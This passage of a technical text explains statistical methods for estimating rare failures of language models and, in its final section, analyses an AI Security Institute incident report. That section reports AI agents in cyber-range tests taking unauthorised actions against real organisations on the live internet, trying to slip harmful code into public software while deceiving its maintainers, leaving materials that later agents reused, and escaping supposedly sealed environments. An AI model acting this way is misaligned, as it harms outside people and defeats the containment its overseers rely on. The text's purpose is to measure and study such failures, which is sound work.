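If channel A has a 0.001 probability of failing and channel B has a 0.05 probability of being imperfect, the bound on the probability that both fail is 0.00005. The bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the channels don't have to fail independently when B is imperfect. When both inputs are uncertain, the assessor multiplies their bounds and adds the doubts about each. An assessor who is 95% confident in each bound can therefore be 90% confident in the product.

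### Near misses and the danger of adding them up

The system in the worked example has an accident about once in 900,000 years, but dangerous events are about 900 times as frequent. The NRC's accident sequence precursor programme, which began in 1979, uses such near misses. For each event, analysts enter what happened into the plant's risk model and calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the event would have led to core damage. They treat every observed failure as a failure, and assume that the equipment that worked could have failed with its normal probability.

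If a dangerous event reached the system in the worked example while pump B was broken, the value would be 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.011. With no equipment broken, it would be 0.0011. The programme also covers faults that workers find when no dangerous event has occurred. If B had been broken for a year, analysts would multiply the 0.001 chance of a dangerous event in that year by the increase in the system's failure probability, which gives about 0.00001. If A had been broken for a year instead, the value would be about 0.001. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its value is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

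It is tempting to add up all these values and divide by the years of operation to estimate how often accidents happen. In the worked system, the sum would be more than twice the true accident frequency, assuming that components fail on demand because they were already broken:

| Kind of near miss | Average addition per year (millionths) |
|---|---|
| Dangerous events, at 0.0011 each | 1.1 |
| Periods with A broken | 1.0 |
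| Periods with B broken | 0.1 |
| Periods with C broken | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.3 |
| True accident frequency | 1.1 |

Using only the dangerous events gives the right answer. Adding the periods with broken equipment counts the same accidents again, because an accident needs both. The sum counts an accident twice if A fails and three times if both pumps fail.

Leaving out the faults removes the double counting, but the sum still depends on the risk model. If A were ten times as likely to fail as the model assumes, the correct value for a dangerous event would be 0.0101, yet analysts would keep entering 0.0011 until they saw A fail. A single event can also make up most of the sum, since one year with A broken adds as much as a hundred years with B broken. A safer method is to use near misses to estimate the frequency of dangerous events and the components' failure probabilities separately, and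 then put both into the model.

*CUBICS* (2026), which estimates the performance of machine-learning components in different situations, lists near misses with tests and field data as evidence for safety claims. But near misses are harder to use without a model like the one for the valve and pumps, because a near miss then has no obvious numerical value.

### HIP-LLM: pooling the tasks of one language model

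*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HIP-LLM, first released in November 2025, which applies a hierarchical model to the tasks of a single language model. The paper defines reliability as the probability that the language model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, where the tasks must be independent draws from the operational profile.

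HIP-LLM groups tasks into subdomains, such as basic Python programming, and subdomains into domains, such as coding. Within a domain, the subdomains' success probabilities come from a common beta distribution, like the valves' failure probabilities. The distribution's mean μ has a beta prior, and its strength ν has a gamma prior. Few assessors could defend exact values for the four parameters of these priors, so HIP-LLM accepts a range for each, tries many combinations and reports the lowest and highest results. For example, an assessor might expect a reliability of 0.8 to 0.9 in reasoning tasks and give that expectation as much weight as 30 to 100 earlier observations.

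A domain's reliability is the weighted average of its subdomains' reliabilities, and the whole model's reliability is the weighted average of its domains' reliabilities. The weights come from the operational profile.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding sets, MBPP (basic Python) and DS-1000 (data science), and two reading sets, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and RACE-H (multiple choice). They started each task in a fresh session. The table shows the share of tasks each model got right on the first attempt.

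| Task set | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| DS-1000 | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| BoolQ | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| RACE-H | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.840 | 0.859 |

The weights are proportional to the size of the task sets, 85% for reading and 15% for coding, because there were no usage data. The clearest result is the effect of the weights. When the share of RACE-H in the reading tasks rises from 10% to 90%, the simple weighted accuracy of GPT-4o falls from 0.87 to 0.59, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls only from 0.89 to 0.85. A single reliability figure for GPT-4o would therefore mean little without the operational profile used to calculate it.

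HIP-LLM estimates that each of the four models has a probability of about 0.80 to 0.87 of succeeding on its next task. Even at 0.87, the chance of ten successes in a row is only 25%, so long runs without failure are unlikely. The ranking of the models is doubtful, because the text puts GPT-4o second overall but the accuracies in the table would put it last, at about 0.68.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true reliability, 0.586. With 1,900 tasks and weights based on the size of the data sets, HIP-LLM's median estimates ranged from 0.571 to 0.575, and a simple model with a uniform prior gave 0.573. With the true weights, HIP-LLM's medians ranged from 0.574 to 0.582, and the simple model gave 0.578. HIP-LLM was therefore about as accurate as the simple model, but its range of estimates also showed how far the answer depended on the prior. With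 19,000 tasks, two of HIP-LLM's three published ranges of medians lie entirely below the matching 90% intervals. A median can't fall outside its own 90% interval, so some of these figures must be wrong.

The priors in the main experiment also allowed little borrowing. The expected value of ν was at most 25, while even MBPP had 257 tasks, so the rest of the coding domain typically got less than a tenth of the weight in the MBPP estimate. The experiment therefore hardly tests whether pooling helps when data are sparse.

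HIP-LLM assumes that subdomains within a domain are similar enough to share a distribution, and that failures in one domain are no evidence about another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that coding and law, for example, rely on largely separate skills and training data. But the same weights produce all the answers, so a flaw in training could affect both domains. Users who doubt that two domains are independent can make them subdomains of a larger one.

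The tasks must also be independent, which excludes agents that carry information from one task to the next, unless the analyst counts the whole run as one task. To check the effect of memory, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept one session open for about 300 BoolQ questions. They raised the assumed success probability from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945, and found that the results shifted smoothly. This shows the effect of changing the average, but not how much wider the uncertainty becomes when failures cluster.

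The choice of group would matter much more for rare, dangerous failures than for wrong answers on a reading test. Suppose a model handles 50 dangerous requests without a failure, and an analyst pools them with ordinary tasks that fail 10% of the time, using ν = 25. The estimated failure probability for dangerous requests would be 2.5/75, or 3.3%, entirely because of failures on the ordinary tasks.

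## Estimating rare failures of language models by directed sampling and extrapolation

Pooling borrows records from other tasks because dangerous requests are scarce. Another option is to run the model more, since a language model, unlike valve A, can run as often as its developer can pay for. Even millions of runs may not be enough if the failure is very rare, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each run. *Directed sampling* makes failures more frequent and corrects the count afterwards. *Extrapolation* measures failures where they are common and extends the trend to where they are rare.

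### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling draws n requests from the operational profile, runs the model on them and counts the failures. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of the true failure probability p, a tester needs

n = (1.96 / 0.1)² × (1 − p)/p

For p = 10^−5, this comes to about 38 million trials, with 384 expected failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives ten million for the same p because it requires only a standard error of 10%, which puts the estimate within 10% of the truth about two times in three.

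Such small probabilities matter because popular models receive many requests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a failure with a probability of 0.00001 per message would happen about 25,000 times a day.

The failure probability combines two kinds of chance. One is which request arrives, and the other is how the model answers it, because models usually pick each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of weighted options. If P(x) is the share of request x in the operational profile, and r(x) is the probability that the model fails on it,

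p = Σ P(x) × r(x)

Some studies estimate this sum for a large set of requests, and others estimate r(x) for a single request.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws failure-prone requests more often than they occur in use, and counts each failure for less to compensate. (It has nothing to do with importance measures.) Let Q(x) be the share of request x in the altered draw. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

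p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × r(x)

The right-hand side is an average over requests drawn from Q, in which a failure on request x counts as P(x)/Q(x). After n draws from Q, the estimate is therefore

Estimate = (1/n) × (sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the draws on which the model failed)

Over many repetitions, the estimates average exactly p, provided that Q gives some chance to every request on which the model can fail.

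Suppose one request in 1,000 involves an unusual unit of measurement. The model fails on 1% of these requests and never on the others, so p is 0.00001. If a tester draws unusual requests half the time, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 10,000 draws, the tester can expect 5,000 unusual requests and 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001. Plain sampling would take five million draws to produce 50 failures. To estimate p to within 10% with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 76,000 directed draws instead of 38 million plain ones.

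If the model also fails on one ordinary request in 100,000, the true failure probability doubles to 0.00002. The 10,000 draws include only 5,000 ordinary requests, and there is a 95% chance that none of them fails. The estimate then stays at about 0.00001, half the true value, and the error can't be detected from the data. In the other 5% of cases, the sample includes an ordinary failure with a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to about 0.00021, ten times too high. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average to the true value, but almost none of them would be close to it.

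### Rare tokens in very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such estimates against direct measurements in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The inputs were random strings from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, with each token drawn independently. The models always output the highest-scoring token, and the task was to estimate how often this would be a particular rare token.

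For each source and model, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) and selected 256 tokens whose probabilities lay between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would almost always find no instance of a given token.

They tried two versions of importance sampling. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it raises the target token's score on average. The other changes one input token at a time and favours whole inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together, for example when the target scores highly only if the last two input tokens match.

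They also tried two methods that extrapolate from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough for very rare outputs to appear. The method assumes the two parts are independent, the same assumption made about pumps B and C in the worked system.

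Importance sampling generally did best, but extrapolating from activations also beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an actual input that triggers the failure, and it gives an estimate of zero if it finds none.

### Arithmetic problems with concentrated failures

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school arithmetic problems to create about 100,000 versions of each template. Each model answered a problem several times, and they counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong, which filters out occasional errors and leaves the systematic ones.

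The systematic failures were highly concentrated on particular inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio included one cup of water, which the model tended to convert into teaspoons unnecessarily.

Kim and colleagues found these patterns automatically with the *cross-entropy method*. The first round draws problems uniformly, and each later round shifts towards the names and numbers that appear in the failures. After ten rounds, the sampler concentrates on failure-prone problems. It still takes between 10% and 50% of its draws from the original distribution, so it can reach every problem. With a 10% share, no failure can have a weight above 10.

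Directed sampling usually reduced the number of draws needed for the same precision by a factor of 1 to 17. The study's headline factor of 156 comes from one template with Gemini, and only when 10% of the draws came from the original distribution. With 30% and 50%, the factors were 85 and 83. On a template that Gemini failed 2.59% of the time, the failures were more spread out, and directed sampling did not reduce the number of draws needed.

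"Five nines" means 99.999% success, or a failure probability of 0.00001. But the lowest failure probability that Kim and colleagues highlight is 0.000254, about 25 times higher. For models that never failed on a template, they give the exact upper bound for a million draws, 0.0000053, which plain sampling would also have given. The cross-entropy method can't help in these cases because it needs some failures to start from. If p is 0.00001 and each of the ten rounds has 10,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that no failure appears and the sampling distribution never changes.

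The study shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in reliability. On one template, gpt-oss and Qwen both answered more than 99.9% of problems correctly, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. The worked system's accident frequency is already a product of this kind, 0.001 dangerous events a year times a 0.0011 chance that the protection then fails. In general, if a run can reach the event only by passing levels 1 to K in order,

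P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(level K given level K − 1)

A tester starts many runs and keeps those that reach level 1. The tester then copies the kept runs to restore the original number, continues each copy with new random choices, and repeats this at every later level. The fraction of runs that reach each level estimates one factor in the product.

With five levels that each have a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.00001. Estimating it to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 17,000 runs per level, or 86,000 in total, compared with 38 million for plain sampling. These figures assume that the runs at each level are independent, but copies of the same run share a history, so the saving is smaller in practice.

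In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the benchmark of Wu and Hilton. They worked with activations instead of text, and defined the levels by how far the target token's score fell short of the highest other score. At each level, they discarded the activations that fell furthest short, copied the rest and changed the copies slightly, using a distribution fitted to real activations to keep the copies plausible. They repeated this until the target token had the highest score.

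### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

To compare methods, researchers need a penalty for errors that works across many orders of magnitude. Wu and Hilton used

Penalty = R − ln R − 1, where R = (true probability)/(estimate)

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

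Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate v, it is

Penalty = ∫ from q to v of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε prevents an infinite penalty at zero, and α controls how much more an underestimate is penalized than an equally large overestimate. When α is 2 and ε is 0, this is the penalty Wu and Hilton used. When α is about 1.5, both errors receive about the same penalty. The penalty is always lowest when the estimate equals the true value, so a method can't improve its expected score by deliberately estimating too high or too low. When averaging over many tokens, Parulekar and Liu also reweight the penalties so that the most common tokens don't dominate.

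Which method did best depended on the penalty α. With α at 1.5, splitting beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures could reasonably prefer it for that reason, but should choose the penalty before seeing the results. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

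Even the reference values are uncertain, because a token with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. The methods' errors are larger and appear to vary from token to token by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Splitting can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore present their method as a diagnostic that testers should combine with other checks.

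### Copying the most promising half-written answers

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physics simulations, estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The model starts many responses at once and pauses after every few tokens. At each pause, the method sorts the partial responses into groups, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts the responses' weights to keep each group's total the same, so the estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped.

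Suppose 1,000 half-written stories each have a weight of 0.001, and 900 are cheerful while 100 are menacing. The method could continue with 500 of each. Each cheerful story would then have a weight of 0.9/500, or 0.0018, and each menacing one 0.1/500, or 0.0002. More of the samples would come from menacing stories, which may turn toxic, but each toxic ending from them would count for less.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and used a classifier to decide which stories were toxic. For one prompt, about a million plain samples gave an estimated probability of 0.0000124 that a story would be toxic. The weighted ensemble used 14,336 samples per estimate, and one version averaged 0.0000125 over 40 repetitions, an error of 1%.

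That agreement must be partly luck, because the reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories. The estimates also had a standard deviation of 0.0000207 between repetitions, larger than the probability itself, so even the average of 40 repetitions has a standard error of about 26%. Liu and colleagues estimate that plain sampling would need only about twice as many samples to be as precise. The method's clearest advantage is that it rarely returned zero. This version did so in about 6% of repetitions, while plain sampling with 14,336 samples would do so 84% of the time.

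The result also depends on how the method groups the half-written stories. Good versions grouped them by the model's activations early in the story, when the text gives few clues, and by the classifier's score later. With random groups, the method returned zero 91% of the time and was less efficient than plain sampling.

For larger models, Liu and colleagues used prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. On a disinformation prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had a failure probability of 0.0259 in 10,000 plain samples, and the weighted ensemble's estimate averaged 0.0223 over five repetitions of 1,024 samples each. The standard deviation between repetitions was 0.0052, about what plain sampling would give with the same number of samples. Directed sampling has little room to improve on plain sampling when failures are this common, so these results provide little evidence about how well it estimates rare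 failures.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Directed sampling still requires the failure to occur during testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how a model will behave on untried requests. They start from the *elicitation probability* of each test request, which is r(x) in the formula above. Two requests that a model refuses every time in testing can have elicitation probabilities as different as 10^−4 and 10^−12. The researchers can calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, so they can measure even very small values without repeated sampling.

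The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability r into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln r)

For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line:

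ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. About one request in n should exceed the score at which this probability is 1/n, so the forecast for the highest score among n requests is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting back gives r(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). This means −ln r(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

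Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^−9 among 100 requests and 10^−6 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues at the same rate:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−9 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10^−6 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10^−4 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.017 (forecast) |

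Small errors in the measurements cause larger errors in the forecast the further it extrapolates beyond them. If the second measurement had been about a third as large, at 10^−6.5, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been about a fifth as large.

A developer can also use the forecast distribution to calculate the chance that the model fails at least once when it answers each of n requests once. This chance is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ), where rᵢ is the elicitation probability of request i. It can be large when there are many requests, even if each has a small elicitation probability.

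Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 requests for each of the 19. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten. The share within a factor of ten was 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

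However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were useful, but a developer would not know in advance which ones were badly wrong.

### Making failures common and extrapolating back

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, deal with failures that *fine-tuning*, additional training for a specific purpose, has made rare. Their method, ALE, estimates the failure probability on a fixed prompt. It compares the model before fine-tuning (M) with the model after it (N) and creates a family of models by changing the probability of each possible next token:

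ln p_α(token) = ln p_M(token) + α × [ln p_M(token) − ln p_N(token)] − constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the fine-tuned model when α is −1 and the original model when α is 0. Higher values move the result further in the direction opposite to fine-tuning.

For example, suppose a single token decides whether a line of code is insecure. The odds of the insecure token are 1 to 1,000 in the original model and 1 to 100,000 in the fine-tuned one, so raising α by 1 multiplies the odds by 100. The failure probability is about 1% when α is 0.5, 9% when it is 1, and 91% when it is 2. The logarithm of this probability rises almost in a straight line while failures are uncommon, then flattens as the probability approaches one.

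A tester can therefore measure the failure probability and the slope of its logarithm at a higher α, then extrapolate in a straight line back to α = −1. For the fine-tuned model, starting from α = 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.0000106, close to the true 0.00001. Starting from α = 1 gives 0.000021, about twice the true value, because the logarithm is no longer linear in α by that point.

ALE chooses the starting point by generating outputs at many values of α and measuring how far their distribution has moved from the original model's. Nobody has to check these outputs for failures. It then picks a high α that still seems to lie on the straight part, generates 1,024 new outputs there and checks each one. If P* is the failure probability at the chosen value α*, and s is the slope, the estimate at any lower value β is

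P(β) = P* × exp[(β − α*) × s]

The same batch can be used to estimate the slope s, by calculating from the token probabilities how quickly each failing output becomes more likely as α rises, then averaging these rates over the failing outputs.

In one test, Reichherzer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to complete a line of code that compares two secret values. A plain equality check counts as a failure because the time it takes can leak information about the values. Two thousand outputs from either model typically contain no failures. 124 of 1,024 outputs failed when α was 4.5.

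The test of ALE covered 41 cases, 29 with short expressions and 12 with longer functions. In 37 of them, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4, and the failure probabilities went as low as a few in 100,000. Every case had at least five failures in the direct count, so the test excluded failures too rare to count, for which ALE would be most useful.

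ALE mainly reduces the number of outputs that have to be checked. For the short expressions, it needed 14,300 checked outputs, compared with 56,100 for a version of importance sampling that Reichherzer and colleagues ran on the same cases. But ALE generated 50,200 outputs in total, almost as many, and its typical error was larger, a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.19. It is therefore most useful when checking an output takes much more work than generating it, for example when an expert has to read it. It also requires the token probabilities of both models, which outside auditors often can't get.

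### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can only reweight the failures that its sampler produces. The longer functions in the ALE study are a good test of this limit because they could fail in several ways. The next table shows some of the results. Coverage is the share of failures in the direct count whose code also appeared among the failures at the higher α. A ratio of 1 means that the estimate matches the direct count.

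| Task and training step | Direct count | Coverage | ALE's ratio to the count | Importance sampling's ratio, same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, step 10 | 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 502, step 8 | 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 502, step 9 | 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 329, step 7 | 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 400, step 10 | 0.00019 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

With no coverage, importance sampling gave one estimate almost 80 times too low and another 11 times too high. Ordinary requests caused the same kinds of error in the example with unusual units, where the estimate was usually too low and occasionally far too high. The 95% interval for the lowest ratio was only 0.008 to 0.02, so an auditor couldn't tell from it that anything was missing. An auditor can't calculate the coverage either, because that requires the direct count these methods are meant to avoid.

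ALE did much better in the first two cases, although the failures it used had nothing in common with those it was meant to predict. This may have been partly luck, since as α rises, different kinds of failure need not become more likely at the same rate. In the third case, its estimate was too low by a factor of eight.

A sampler can also miss failures when the definition of a failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the classifier score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 0.000044 to 0.00029, and reused their existing samples. Two methods that had concentrated on the most toxic stories gave estimates about 60% too low, while the weighted ensemble was wrong by 1% to 14%.

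Drawing part of the sample from the original distribution, as Kim and colleagues do, gives only limited protection against missing unexpected failures. If 1,000 of 10,000 draws come from the original distribution and show no such failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003 on the probability of these failures, which is 300 times the probability the tester may be trying to measure.

### When the tail changes shape

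Extrapolation assumes that a trend continues beyond the data. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test set of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores won't reflect it. Over ten million requests, the phrase would cause about ten failures that the forecast couldn't have included. The valve that sticks only at accident pressure is a similar case.

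A developer can check the trend within the available data, for example by using 1,000 requests to forecast the result for 100,000 and then measuring it. Jones and colleagues tested their method this way, drawing the test and deployment requests from the same source. A successful check makes the next extrapolation more believable, but a new kind of failure can still appear beyond the largest sample. Real users may also send requests that differ from those in the test.

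### When the failure detector is wrong

All these methods need something to decide which outputs are failures. For large samples, this is usually an automatic detector, which flags some safe outputs and misses some failures. If it catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe outputs,

Share of outputs flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the true failure probability is 0.001%, or 0.00001, and the detector catches every failure but has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A million outputs would then give the following counts:

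| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 10 |
| Safe outputs | 999,990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,010 |

About 99% of the flags are false, and the share of outputs flagged is 101 times the true failure probability. Subtracting the expected false positives would work only if the tester knew the false-positive rate very precisely. A 1% error in that rate, such as 0.101% instead of 0.1%, is as large as the failure probability itself. To keep the resulting error to at most 10% of the failure probability, the tester would have to measure the false-positive rate to within one part in a thousand. With 95% confidence, that takes nearly four billion outputs already known to be safe.

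Several of the studies avoid this problem because their failures are easy to recognise. A particular token either appears or doesn't, and an arithmetic problem has a known answer. Liu and colleagues instead define a failure by the classifier's score, so strictly speaking they estimate how often the classifier flags a story. A false-positive rate of one in 80,000 could explain all 13 stories flagged as toxic in their reference sample.

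According to Reichherzer and colleagues, OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's responses to 100,000 artificial prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses, or about 170. If the monitor's false-positive rate were 0.1%, about 100 of those flags would be false.

Importance sampling doesn't remove false positives by itself. In the example with unusual units, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about five false alarms among the 5,000 ordinary requests. Each has a weight of about 2, so together they would add 0.001 to an estimate that should be 0.00001. ALE is less sensitive to false positives because failures are common where it measures them. In the Qwen example, the same rate would add about one false alarm to the 124 failures. But if the tester used the same outputs for importance sampling, that false alarm would have a weight of about one and would again add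 about 0.001 to the estimate.

The best remedy for false alarms is to have people review the flagged outputs, and directed sampling makes this practical. To measure a probability of 0.00001 to within 10% by plain sampling, reviewers would have to sort through about 38,000 false alarms to confirm 384 failures. In the example with unusual units, 76,000 draws give the same precision, and reviewers would see about 76 false alarms and 380 failures.

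Missed failures are harder to deal with, because searching for them among millions of unflagged outputs is another rare-event problem. A detector that misses half of all failures halves the estimate. A tester can insert known failures to see how many the detector catches, but this covers only the kinds of failure the tester thought to insert. Reviewing unflagged outputs from a model like ALE's, in which failures are common, may be more informative. If the detector missed a fifth of the 124 failures in the Qwen example, reviewers would find about 25 of them among roughly 900 unflagged outputs.

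## Assessing a frontier AI model

Directed sampling and extrapolation only work if testers know which failure they are looking for. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found failures it had not set out to measure. Its testers were comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in ten of 122 runs with seven models, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

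AISI counted 19 such actions, including attempts to get harmful code into public software and deceive its maintainers. The most serious attempts failed, and the investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. The record is small, but it can support an estimate because it includes the number of runs.

### Ten runs out of 122

The run is a sensible unit because each run gave an agent a single task and a chance to stay within its limits. The observed fraction is 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with an exact two-sided 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%.

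The binomial model assumes independent trials, but AISI reports that the 19 actions fell into a few connected behaviours, mostly one agent's sustained activity. An agent that starts a deception usually needs several actions to carry it through, so the later actions add little evidence about how often a new run would go wrong. Counting all 19 as separate failures would nearly double the failure rate, to 16%.

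The ten runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. If this dependence doubled the variance of the count, the 122 runs would be equivalent to 61 independent runs with five failures, and the interval would widen to between 2.7% and 18%.

The rate also differs between models. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed, with 17 unauthorised actions in total. One of its 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed, with two unauthorised actions. The other five models had no failing runs.

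| Model | Runs | Failing runs | Observed fraction | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall 8.2% depends on how many runs each model happened to get. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, we would expect about 26 to have failed.

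If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to fail and all their runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would have at most one of the ten failing runs only 1.7% of the time. This suggests the models differ, but the shared materials weaken the evidence. In the extreme case, one Mythos 5 agent's messages would have led the other eight astray, leaving each model with only one independent failure. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. If Mythos 5 got more of those prompts, part of the difference would come from the test. But the faulty prompts can't explain all the failures, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct prompts.

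Selection also affects these figures, since AISI published them because something had gone wrong. If it had run nine other similar evaluations of the same size without incident, the combined rate would be 10 in 1,220, or 0.8%. AISI is auditing its past evaluations, which should help show how typical these runs were.

### What the rate cannot say about the released product

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers* (filters that block dangerous hacking activity) to measure the most the models could do. AISI stresses that the public can't get the models in this configuration, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

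For a released model, the rate per session would be a product of three factors:

Rate = P(session involves such a task) × P(unauthorised action, given the task) × P(filters fail to stop it)

The tests estimate only the middle factor. Suppose that one session in 10,000 involves a comparable task and the filters miss 10% of unauthorised actions. With the 8.2% from the tests, the rate is about 0.0000008 per session. If one session in 100 involves such a task and the filters miss half, the rate is about 0.0004, or 500 times higher. Even the middle factor could differ in ordinary use, where tasks may be easier and users may give clearer instructions.

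AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. That is reassuring, but it can't serve as a record of zero failures unless someone reports how many ordinary sessions they checked and how.

### Incidents as operating experience

Other incidents came to light at about the same time. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation.

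Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 0.002%, with an exact interval of 0.0004% to 0.006%. The rate in AISI's tests is almost 4,000 times as high, but the two rates measure different things because AISI's agents could reach the internet in every run, while Anthropic's could do so only if the environment was misconfigured. Estimating how often the models misbehave when they have access requires dividing the number of incidents by the number of misconfigured runs. The estimate would be 10% if there were 30 such runs and 0.01% if there were 30,000. The rate across all runs measures how often both the containment and the model failed.

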